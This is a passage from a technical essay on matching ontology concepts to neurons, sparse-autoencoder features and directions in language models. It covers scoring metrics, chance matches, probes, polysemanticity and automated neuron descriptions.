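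With 10 positives among 20 sentences, there are 184,756 possible sets of ranks, and the expected number of perfect neurons drops to about 2 per concept. Over 1,641 concepts, that makes about 3,700 false matches, all with the highest possible score. These averages hold even when neurons behave alike, although the false matches then tend to come in groups.

Larger sets solve this particular problem. With 400 positives and 1,000 negatives, the highest AUROC among 414,720 random neurons would be only about 0.58. With 12 positives and 48 negatives, as in the personality questionnaire, it would be about 0.9. So a high best score on 60 sentences is weak evidence, though Harada and Hamada's results don't depend on any single neuron.

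A program can estimate how well the best neuron would score by chance by shuffling the sentences' "positive" and "negative" labels and repeating the search. The sentences and activations stay the same, so this needs no new forward passes. If the best neuron under the real labels does no better than the best one under shuffled labels, the program should report no match. It should also choose neurons using one half of the sentences and report their scores on the other half, because the top score in a large search almost always overstates how well the neuron matches the concept.

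Significance tests need the same care. Saki Norouzi and colleagues looked for neurons in Llama 3 8B that help predict nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. They ranked neurons by their contribution to the predicted word and, in each layer, took the 100 that appeared most often for each part of speech. They then kept those whose counts across the four categories differed from the expected counts at $p < 0.05$. This allows up to 12,800 candidates (100 neurons × 4 categories × 32 layers), of which about 640 would pass by chance. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests would lower it to about 0.000004. Even then, with enough data, a neuron with only a slight preference for nouns can pass. They also tested the selected neurons as a group on new sentences, which is better evidence than the *p*-values.

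*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience experiment in which a brain scan of a dead fish appeared to show activity because the researchers hadn't corrected for the number of tests. The paper warns of a deeper problem in AI, where several interpretability methods, including trained classifiers and sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of random networks. Shuffling the labels wouldn't reveal this problem, because a random network still processes different words differently, so some of its neurons may really separate sentences that contain "dog" from those that don't.

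### Rare concepts

A neuron can also pass a balanced test for good reasons and still be nearly useless on ordinary text. Suppose it is active on 90% of the tokens that express a concept and on 1% of all others. If half of the test tokens express the concept, its precision is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.01} \approx 99\%$$

Now suppose that the concept accounts for one token in 10,000, which is more than most entries in WordNet do. A million tokens contain 100 that express it, and the neuron is active on 90 of them. It is also active on 1% of the other 999,900, or about 9,999. Its precision is 90/10,089, or just under 1%, even though the neuron itself hasn't changed.

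The neuron could reach at least 50% precision on such text only if it were active on no more than about one in 11,000 of the other tokens. A test with 1,000 negative sentences can barely measure a rate that low. The usual test sets can rule neurons out, but they can't establish that a neuron responds only to a rare concept.

Taking the highest activation in a sentence makes false alarms more visible. If the neuron's false alarms are independent, it has an 18% chance of at least one in a 20-token sentence. In a balanced test on such sentences, with one concept token in each positive sentence, its precision would be about 83% instead of 99%. AP may be higher because it accounts for activation strength, and a neuron's strongest activations may be much more specific than its weak ones.

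The program can estimate a neuron's precision on ordinary text without labels for the whole corpus. It runs the model on a large corpus, samples a few hundred of the tokens on which the neuron is active, and has a person or another model judge whether the concept applies to each. Sampling weak and strong activations separately would show whether a higher threshold improves precision.

### Other scores for the same neuron

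AP and AUROC depend only on the order of the sentences. Most alternatives require a threshold above which a neuron counts as active. F1 combines precision and recall, where recall is the share of positives that the neuron catches. Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap ratio $J$ again, this time between the sentences on which the neuron is active and those to which the concept applies. If TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct detections, false alarms and misses, then

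$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN} = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}$$

IoU always rises with F1, so both rank neurons identically at the same threshold. The choice of threshold matters more than which of the two scores is used. In the dog example, raising the threshold from 1 to 3 lowers F1 from 0.86 to 0.80 and IoU from 0.75 to 0.67. The threshold can be either a single value for all neurons or a percentile of each neuron's own activations.

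Another option is to subtract the neuron's average activation on negatives from its average on positives. This difference is $4.0 - 0.6 = 3.4$ for the dog neuron. It's quick to compute, but it depends on the neuron's scale. A neuron whose activations were all ten times as large would score 34, although it would separate the sentences no better. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the neuron's activations removes the effect of scale.

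There is no standard metric for scoring a neuron against a concept. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) lists earlier studies that used recall, precision, F1, IoU, accuracy, AUC and several kinds of correlation, some on whole inputs and some on single tokens or pixels. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even for the same concept. For an ontology, AP seems a sensible first filter because it needs no threshold for each neuron and penalizes false positives among the highest activations. It should be reported with its chance level and an estimate of precision on ordinary text.

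### Ranking neurons with a trained probe

All of these scores consider one neuron at a time. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict the concept from many neurons together. In the linear version,

$$P(\text{concept} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

where $x$ is the vector of activations and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The researcher then ranks the neurons by the size of their weights, $|w_i|$.

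A neuron can have a large weight in the probe without responding to the concept. Suppose neuron A is active on both dogs and bad weather, and neuron B only on bad weather. The probe can detect dogs by subtracting B from A, so B gets a large negative weight even though it doesn't respond to dogs. B's weight is useful for reading the concept out of the model, but it would be a mistake to list B under "dog" in the ontology.

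The penalty on the weights also affects the ranking. If two neurons carry the same signal, an L1 penalty (on the sum of the absolute weights) tends to keep one neuron's weight and set the other's to zero, while an L2 penalty (on the sum of their squares) spreads the weight over both. AP would give both neurons the same score. The ranking also depends on the scale of the activations. Sajjad and colleagues note that the variance of neurons differs strikingly between layers, and recommend standardising activations before training a probe.

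Researchers have often judged such a ranking by training a probe on the top neurons and measuring its accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, argue that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. They studied grammatical properties such as tense and gender in nine languages, using three layers of multilingual BERT. They compared a linear probe, a Gaussian probe (which assumes activations follow a bell curve) and a ranking by difference in averages. They then gave each probe the other methods' rankings, the same rankings reversed, and a random ranking.

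In about half of the 156 cases, the good rankings beat the random one and the random one beat the reversed ones, as expected. In the rest, either probe with a random or even reversed ranking could beat the other with its supposedly best neurons. With small sets of neurons, the linear probe did better with the Gaussian probe's ranking than with its own. The Gaussian probe was also better at learning arbitrary labels for words, which suggests that some of its accuracy came from memorising the vocabulary.

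Their other objection is that a probe finds information the model may not use. To check, they shifted the top-ranked neurons toward the values typical of another grammatical form and counted how often the model then predicted the same word in the wrong form. For singular and plural in Spanish, in the last layer, this happened for 40% of predictions when they shifted 80 neurons ranked by difference in averages. It happened for 23% with 150 neurons from the linear probe's ranking, and for 16% with 140 from the Gaussian probe's. Ranking by difference in averages had usually done worst in the probing tests, so a researcher relying on those tests would have discarded the method that best found the neurons the model uses.

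In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) show that a probe's accuracy can reveal little about how well its neurons were chosen, because random neurons give most of the same accuracy. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from BERT's neurons. Probes trained on 30 random neurons per layer had an average accuracy of 81%, and those trained on 100 had 92%. With 100 neurons, the best ranking method reached 98%, and ranking by the difference in averages reached 96%.

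Fan and colleagues then compared the top 10 to 50 neurons from six ranking methods. The neurons selected by the difference in averages overlapped by up to 66% with those from a probe that combines L1 and L2 penalties, and by up to 55% with those from an L1 probe. But the L2 probe's selections never overlapped by more than 29% with another method's, and IoU and the difference in averages shared at most 30%, even though both work directly from activations. Random selections overlapped by less than 3%, so all of the methods detect some signal, but they often select different neurons.

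Fan and colleagues propose treating agreement between methods as a sign of correctness, and by that standard the difference in averages did best. Agreement is a reasonable rough guide, but methods can also agree because they share a bias. If every test set contains the keyword, every method will find the neuron that detects the keyword. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods could outvote a better one. The L1 probe and the combined probe, for example, are closely related and overlapped by up to 64%.

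Both studies ranked coordinates of a layer's output, which has no privileged basis, so information may be spread over more coordinates there than in the feed-forward neurons. Neither included AP in its comparison. AP and a difference in averages both take little compute, so a program that maps an ontology can at least run both on the same activations and flag the concepts for which their results differ.

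### Mapping a formal ontology

One clear advantage of probes is that they can find a concept that no single neuron represents. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2021), in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI*, used this to connect image classifiers to a formal ontology. They trained three networks to recognise different types of train in simple drawings. Their ontology defined the types through logical rules. For example, a train with a reinforced car and a passenger car is a war train. For each concept, they trained a small "mapping network" to predict from the classifier's activations whether the concept applied to a drawing. The largest had layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons, and 800 labelled drawings were enough to train the mapping networks.

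A mapping network that size can combine activations in ways the classifier doesn't, so it might compute the concept itself. The ontology provided a check, because its rules show which concepts help determine a given type of train, and training encourages a classifier to learn only those. The mapping networks generally did best on these relevant concepts. Having an open-roofed car was irrelevant to all three types, and the mapping networks couldn't extract that concept from any of the classifiers. If they had been computing the concepts themselves, relevance should have made less difference. The check is harder to apply to a language model, since almost any concept can help predict some text.

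De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also looked for the activations that each mapping network needed. They started with the layers nearest the output, repeatedly removed the least important fifth of the inputs, retrained the mapping network, and kept the smallest set that gave the best accuracy. On average, this kept about 5% of roughly 10,500 activations, with similar accuracy, though it doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set. "Empty train" needed 2 activations and "war train" 4. "Has a freight wagon" needed 453 in one classifier, 519 in another and 2,374 in the third, so the number of neurons a concept needs depends on the network as well as on the concept.

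## When a concept needs more than one neuron

A model can represent a concept well even if no single neuron scores well for it, as probably happened with freight wagons in de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite's image classifiers. Whether a group of neurons can score well for such a concept depends on where its examples lie relative to all the others.

### One boundary or several

Each sentence can be pictured as a dot on a sheet of paper, placed according to the model's activations. Sentences about dogs are red dots and all other sentences are grey. A unit with a linear threshold corresponds to a straight line across the sheet and is active for every dot on one side. If the red dots are in a corner, one line can separate them from the grey dots. If grey dots surround them, any line with all the red dots on one side has some grey dots there too. Three lines may still work, because they can form a triangle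 that contains the red dots and excludes the grey ones. The program then counts the concept as present only when all three units are active.

Zhang and colleagues turn this picture into two theorems. The convex hull of a set of dots, written Conv, is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. If $C$ is the set of the concept's examples and $D$ is everything else in the data, then one unit can separate them exactly when

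$$\text{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\text{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing$$

so the red band and the grey band must not meet. (The bar adds the edge of a set, which matters only when there are infinitely many dots.) A group of units that must all be active can separate them exactly when

$$\text{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{D} = \varnothing$$

This condition is weaker, because the grey dots no longer need a band of their own and only have to stay outside the red one. If there are finitely many dots and every grey dot is outside the red band, one line per grey dot is enough, since a line can separate each of them from the band. But no fence around the red dots can exclude a grey dot inside the red band, because a region bounded by straight lines in this way contains every point between any two of its points. Therefore, no group of neurons of any size can isolate a concept whose examples form two clumps with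 another concept in between.

The sheet of paper is misleading because it has only two dimensions, while the residual stream of Llama 3 8B has 4,096. A typical test set has 1,400 sentences. With fewer points than dimensions, the hulls of any two groups of points almost never meet, even if the labels are random, so a perfect boundary for "dog" exists on nearly any such test set. If no neuron matches, the more likely reason is that training didn't put a neuron's boundary there. The theorems describe which units could exist, and they are restrictive only when $C$ includes all possible sentences about dogs instead of a small sample.

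They also apply to SAE features with a ReLU, whereas most current models have gated neurons, which multiply two numbers as in Llama 3:

$$h_i = \text{SiLU}(g)\cdot u$$

where $g$ and $u$ are two separate linear readings of the residual vector, and SiLU is a smoothed ReLU that lets small negative values through. The neuron is strongly positive where $g$ and $u$ are both large, so a single gated neuron can combine two boundaries, which would take two ReLU features. Where $g$ is large and $u$ is strongly negative, the neuron is strongly negative, and that region may correspond to a different concept. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that neurons in a gated model have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. This supports scoring each neuron a second time with its sign flipped.

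### More concepts than neurons

Even with ideal geometry, a layer can run out of neurons. A unit is active on only one set of inputs, so it can't exactly match two different concepts. If each concept gets its own group of at most $k$ units out of $d$, the number of concepts can't exceed the number of groups:

$$|\mathcal{C}| \le \sum_{j=1}^{k} \binom{d}{j}$$

Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, has 36 layers of 12,288 feed-forward neurons, according to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website that catalogues its neurons. WordNet has 117,659 synsets, so with one neuron per concept, a single layer could cover about a tenth of them. The whole model has 442,368 neurons, or nearly four per synset, but it also needs neurons for grammar, computer code and other languages.

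Pairs remove the shortage. One layer contains

$$\binom{12288}{2} = 75{,}491{,}328$$

pairs, about 640 for every synset and more than four for each of Wikidata's 17.7 million classes. By this count, 485 neurons would be enough for all of WordNet if each synset could have one neuron or a pair, and 90 would be enough with groups of up to three.

The bound ignores interference between concepts that occur together. Suppose each synset has its own randomly chosen pair of neurons, and ten concepts apply to one token. Ten isn't many, since "dog" alone brings in canine, carnivore and the rest of the chain up to animal. The twenty active neurons form 190 pairs, of which ten are correct. Each of the other 180 has about a 1 in 640 chance of belonging to some synset that doesn't apply, so the program would report 0.3 false concepts on average. With 100 concepts on one token, it would report about 31.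 Zhang and colleagues also caution that counting groups doesn't guarantee that each group is active on a distinct set of inputs, let alone the right set.

### What combining units gains

Zhang and colleagues tested groups of features in SAEs that they trained on labelled data. For each concept, they ranked the features by F1 and then required the best two, the best three and so on to be active together.

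Results on artificial two-dimensional data match the drawing. For a cluster surrounded by other clusters, the best single ReLU feature had an F1 of 0.405, and seven together reached 0.887. A cluster at the edge needed only one feature in a good dictionary, but in a dictionary whose features were poorly placed, the best single feature reached only 0.475, and it took three to reach 0.996. A concept can therefore need several units because of where it lies relative to other concepts, or because of where training happened to place the features.

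The gains on real data varied. One test used photographs from ten classes, which an image model had converted into vectors. For the tench, a fish, five features raised F1 from 0.446 to 0.768. The tench was the easiest of the ten classes for a linear classifier to separate, so its low starting score probably reflects the feature dictionary more than the geometry of the vectors. In another test, on sentences from Yelp reviews, the gain was smaller: three features raised F1 for one-star reviews from 0.541 to 0.590.

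Adding units doesn't help indefinitely. Suppose there are 100 dog sentences and 900 others, and each feature is active on 95% of the dog sentences and on 200 of the others, independently of the other features. One feature has an F1 of 0.48. Requiring two features to be active raises F1 to 0.77, because only about 44 of the other sentences activate both. Requiring four raises it to 0.89. Requiring ten excludes the other sentences but also misses 40 of the dog sentences, so F1 falls to 0.75. Zhang and colleagues also found that F1 rose and then fell in SAEs of intermediate sparsity. In very sparse SAEs, where each feature covers only part of a concept, F1 usually fell as soon as they added a second feature.

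Whether a group or a single feature matches a concept best also depends on the type of SAE. Among ReLU SAEs, a group gave the best score for 13 of 15 concepts (ten image classes and five star ratings). But when Zhang and colleagues included Top-K SAEs, which keep only the $k$ strongest features for each input, a single Top-K feature gave the best overall score for 12 of the 15. Whether a Top-K feature is active depends on the strength of many other features, so a single good match doesn't prove that the model, or even the SAE, computes the concept in one place.

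### Sparse probing

Requiring every unit to be active is a strict way to combine them. A sparse probe instead adds up the activations of a few neurons with learned weights, so a strong activation in one can make up for a weak one in another. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used sparse probes to look for over 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

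The difficulty is choosing the neurons. A layer of 12,288 neurons has more than two quintillion groups of five, far too many to try. Gurnee and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Keep the neurons whose average activations differ most between positive and negative examples.
2. Train a linear probe on them and discard those with the smallest weights.
3. Repeat step 2 with fewer and fewer neurons until $k$ remain.
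4. Train a final probe on those $k$ neurons and measure its F1 on new text.

For small $k$, an optimisation method can also find a group of $k$ neurons and prove that it is the best one for the probe's training objective. This partly answers Antverg and Belinkov's objection that probing results mix up the quality of a neuron ranking with the quality of the probe, but it doesn't show that the model uses the group.

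Running the procedure with $k$ from 256 down to 1 shows how widely a concept is spread across neurons. For some properties, one neuron was enough. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that were active almost only on French text, patents or code in the programming language Go. Many programming languages have the keyword "return", but one neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model was active on it only in Go.

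The compound "social security" means something that neither word means alone, so the model has to recognise the combination. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one early layer that were active on the phrase and mostly inactive when only one of the two words appeared. Each neuron was also active on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly, but these phrases differed from neuron to neuron. The sum of the three activations therefore separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the sample. The researchers found similar patterns for all 21 compounds they tested. A single-neuron search would either miss these concepts or, with too few negative examples, return a neuron that also responds to dozens of other phrases.

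A probe that predicts a concept well from several neurons doesn't prove that the concept is in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "athlete". The model might spread the concept over polysemantic neurons, or it might have a separate neuron for each sport, and a probe that adds those up would score just as well. Checking which neurons are active together can distinguish the two cases, since only one of the sport neurons should respond to a given athlete. The check is harder to interpret for a concept such as "living female soccer player", which could combine three monosemantic neurons, for "living", "female" and "soccer". All three would be active together, much as neurons in superposition would be.

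An ontology helps here because it already lists many of the simpler concepts. If the neurons in the group for "athlete" are also the best matches for "footballer", "swimmer" and so on, the program can record "athlete" as a union of its child concepts. If they match no other concept in the ontology, superposition is a more plausible explanation.

A single neuron's errors can also suggest which concept to try next. Low precision with high recall suggests that the neuron represents something broader than the target, so the program should try the parent concept. However, Gurnee and colleagues caution that superposition can also produce this pattern, which all of their compound-word neurons showed. High precision with low recall suggests something narrower, such as a child concept. Sometimes the right category isn't in the list. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers,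 but on ordinary text fewer than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings.

Whether a concept needs more than one neuron also depends on model size. Some factual properties had a dedicated neuron only in larger models. Other properties may split as models grow, so that a neuron for words in capitals is replaced by separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. Setting one French neuron to zero raised average loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest. A mapping made for one model can't simply be applied to a larger one, although the same test sentences can be used to build the new mapping.

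Searching for groups of neurons also makes chance matches much more common. With 10 positives among 20 sentences, a random ranking is perfect, with every positive above every negative, once in 184,756 tries, so a Qwen3-8B layer of 12,288 neurons would rarely contain a perfect neuron by luck. If a program ranked the sentences by the sum of each pair of neurons in that layer, it would find about 409 perfect pairs by luck. Shuffling the labels gives the right baseline only if the program repeats the whole group search on the shuffled data.

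### Curated annotations in a protein model

One of the closest existing parallels to mapping an ontology is work on protein language models, which read chains of amino acids instead of words. Biologists have spent decades labelling the parts of known proteins. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2025) compared both neurons and SAE features in the protein model ESM-2 with annotations from Swiss-Prot, a curated protein database. Because these annotations already mark things like binding sites and functional domains, the researchers didn't need to generate test data with a language model or guess labels from keywords.

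The 2024 preprint reports up to 46 neurons per layer that clearly match a concept, covering 15 concepts. It reports up to 2,548 such SAE features per layer, covering up to 143 concepts. Simon and Zou conclude that the model stores most concepts in superposition.

The gap in concepts covered is large, but two things weaken it as evidence about neurons in general. First, the SAEs offered far more candidates, with roughly 10,000 features against 320 neurons per layer in the smallest version of ESM-2. The matches amount to about 25% of the features and 14% of the neurons. Second, the "neurons" were coordinates of a layer's output, which has no privileged basis. Neurons inside the feed-forward block might well have done better, since Arora and colleagues' circuits became much smaller when they switched to those neurons.

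If both maxima come from the same layer, there were about 18 matching features for every matched concept. Some of these features may respond to narrower variants of a concept that the database doesn't distinguish, and a program that maps each ontology entry to one unit would have to choose among them arbitrarily.

### Are neurons really polysemantic?

The case for using groups of neurons or SAEs rests largely on the view that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. The standard example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues concluded from this mixing that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, still call polysemanticity a key barrier to interpreting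 language models.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata had earlier worked on some of the founding examples and found them convincing, but now interprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector for a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the original's last-layer neurons were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds, but didn't combine unrelated things in one neuron.

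Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. About 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Much of the apparent mixing comes from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect neighbouring patterns too. One neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

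The 90% figure is a preliminary estimate, and Cammarata acknowledges that it depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations one includes. A *Titanic* neuron, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford was more critical, calling the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings.

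In follow-up work, Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's activations by the computation they take part in, instead of by topic. They found that most neurons have a single group, or one that matters far more than the rest, but some are polysemantic. They also found that setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, raised the model's loss by just 2.9%.

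That sparsity result may depend on the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group writing as inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to stay within the same 2.9% rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These counts make it less likely that a single neuron carries everything the model needs for a concept, though they are consistent with the claim that each neuron has one job.

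*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, even though these inputs look unrelated. In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, though those neurons mostly represented related concepts.

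I think these results are encouraging for interpreting neurons, but less so for mapping ontology concepts to them. WordNet has no synset for the spelling "iy", for V shapes or for things named John, so a neuron can have one coherent role and still match no entry. Even if 90% of poles had one role, the share matching a concept in the list could be lower.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, in *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), expect such gaps. They argue that people and machines share some concepts, but that each also has concepts the other lacks. They propose teaching the model new words, each with its own learned vector, for the concepts that only one side has. In one demonstration, a new word let users control the length of the model's answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sets of inputs with a clear unit but no human label are natural candidates for new words.

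There is some evidence that people can learn such concepts without having names for them. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kim had chess grandmasters learn ideas from the chess program AlphaZero by solving puzzles. The grandmasters got better at the puzzles, although it was hard to tell how completely they understood the ideas. A mapping program should therefore be able to leave ontology entries and neurons unmatched, because forcing matches would hide the gaps that Hewitt and colleagues describe.

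### Choosing the unit

Single neurons take the least work to use because they are already in the model and one set of forward passes scores all of them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using the passages that activate them, written descriptions and their effects on the output. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, mostly because the neurons weren't trained for the task.

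A small group of neurons can recover some of the lost accuracy, but the program needs labelled text to choose them and separate text to test them. It also has to report what each neuron contributes, because a group of three sport neurons is a different finding from three polysemantic neurons whose errors cancel out, even if both groups score 0.95. The sparsest group can leave out neurons that carry the same information as its members. To find those, Gurnee and colleagues suggest removing the chosen neurons and searching again.

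SAE features offer many more candidates, which helps with a large ontology, but using them requires training an SAE for every layer of interest. The mapping then depends on the SAE used. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, concepts tended to need larger groups of features in SAEs with more features active per input, so the number of units "tench" requires can differ between two SAEs trained on the same model. The approximation error also grows if the program follows a concept through the model. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that this means inserting several SAEs at once, which may degrade the model more than inserting one.

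A subspace, meaning one or more arbitrary directions in the activations, is the most flexible choice. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the directions along which activations vary most gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did. Storing one direction for every synset in WordNet would take only about 1 GB at two bytes per number. But directions are easy to overfit. With 4,096 weights and 1,400 sentences, a probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones, and many different directions fit equally well. A direction therefore has to be tested on held-out text to show that it has captured the concept, and with an intervention to show that the model uses that direction.

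When mapping a whole ontology, it makes sense to start with single neurons and use a more flexible unit only for the concepts that fail. A pair should replace a single neuron if its gain on held-out text is larger than the gain the best pair achieves with shuffled labels, and the same rule can decide between a pair and a larger group. SAEs and subspaces are then worth the extra work for the remaining concepts. The program should record which kind of unit it used for each concept, because an F1 of 0.9 from one neuron is a much stronger finding than the same score from a direction with 4,096 adjustable weights.

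## Describing neurons first and matching the descriptions to an ontology

A program can also start from the neurons, writing a short description of what activates each one and then finding the ontology entry closest to that description. This method, a form of concept search, needs no test sentences to get started and can find neurons with roles that nobody thought to list. However, it gives every neuron a description and matches every description to an entry, even when the entry doesn't fit.

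### Explain and simulate

The standard method comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. As Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, recount it, the procedure for one neuron is:

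1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Pick the five excerpts with the highest activations.
3. Give these to GPT-4, the explainer, as a list of tokens with an activation next to each, and ask for a short description.
4. Give the description to a simulator, also GPT-4, along with new excerpts but no activations. Ask it to predict the neuron's activation on each token, from 0 to 10.
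5. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

The prediction for a token is an average of the numbers 0 to 10, weighted by the probability that the simulator gives each one. If it puts 70% on 8 and 30% on 6, the prediction is 7.4. The explanation score is then the correlation between the real activations $a_t$ and the simulated ones $s_t$ over all tokens $t$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

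Here is an invented neuron on a five-token sentence, with simulations from two possible descriptions:

| | The | snow | fell | on | Oslo | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | |
| Simulated from "cold weather" | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Simulated from "weather and places" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.53 |

The second description loses points for Oslo. Neither loses any for getting the overall scale wrong, since halving every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged.

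Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample of excerpts may contain almost nothing to predict. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) explains that Bills and colleagues therefore also scored descriptions on a mixture of random excerpts and excerpts that strongly activate the neuron. A good score on that mixture mostly shows that the description fits the neuron's strongest activations.

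The descriptions scored poorly, with an average of 0.151. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and that most of these neurons were "not very interesting". Scores were lower for later layers and larger models, and people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the most confident descriptions had high error rates.

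Some of this was due to the explainer. Lee and colleagues suspected that a long list of tokens and numbers was hard to read, so they gave the explainer the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens. This cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With the weaker GPT-3.5 as explainer, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 the score barely changed, so the format can't have been the main problem.

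Bills and colleagues also searched for directions that are easier to describe than neurons. They started from a random direction in layer 10, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction to fit the description better, and repeated these steps. Atkinson and Feucht report that the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. But the search selects directions for being easy to describe, so the higher score is little evidence that the model uses them.

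### A trained describer

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, trained models specifically for these two jobs and described all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each neuron has two descriptions, one for its positive values and one for its negative values, so there are 917,504 descriptions to match to an ontology. For example, one neuron is most positive on phrases such as "eastern Sierra" and "east coast" and most negative on text about the Pacific Northwest.

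The biggest improvement came from writing many candidate descriptions and keeping the best. For one neuron in the last layer, five candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.86, so a program that kept its first draft could easily have ended up with a poor description. The best candidate listed word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB", while one of the others was "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation".

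Choi and colleagues selected the best of 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons and trained GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, to write similar ones. For each neuron, the final database holds the best of 25 candidates from the trained model. To score so many candidates, they also trained an 8-billion-parameter simulator to output activations directly.

Cost is no longer a good reason to avoid describing neurons first. The whole run cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. The human expert in the comparison needed 3.6 minutes to describe just one of a neuron's two sides, so a person working 2,000 hours a year would need nearly 14 years to describe one side of every neuron.

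On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55. The expert wrote about three versions per neuron, compared with the program's 25. The simulator had also been trained on machine-written descriptions, which could have favoured the program, but the program still scored higher with an ordinary simulator (0.38 against 0.34). Both scores fell with that change, which shows how much they depend on the simulator, so 0.61 should not be read as four times better than the 0.151 from 2023.

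These descriptions still rest on a neuron's strongest activations, and Choi and colleagues note that the behaviour they want to understand sometimes depends on weaker ones. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. A lookup would still match such a neuron to "Bible".

### Several descriptions for one neuron

One description can't do justice to a neuron with several unrelated roles. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, give each role its own description:

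1. GPT-4o drafts broad descriptions from excerpts that strongly activate the neuron, keeping every plausible cue.
2. It splits the drafts into separate statements, each beginning "This neuron activates when".
3. A clustering algorithm groups statements with similar meanings, and the program keeps the most central one in each group.
4. GPT-4o rewrites each of these for up to five rounds, with eight new versions per round, guided by the scores of earlier versions.

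They ran this on four layers in each of three models:

| Model | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting | Roles per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 | 4.5–5.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 | 2.3–2.4 |

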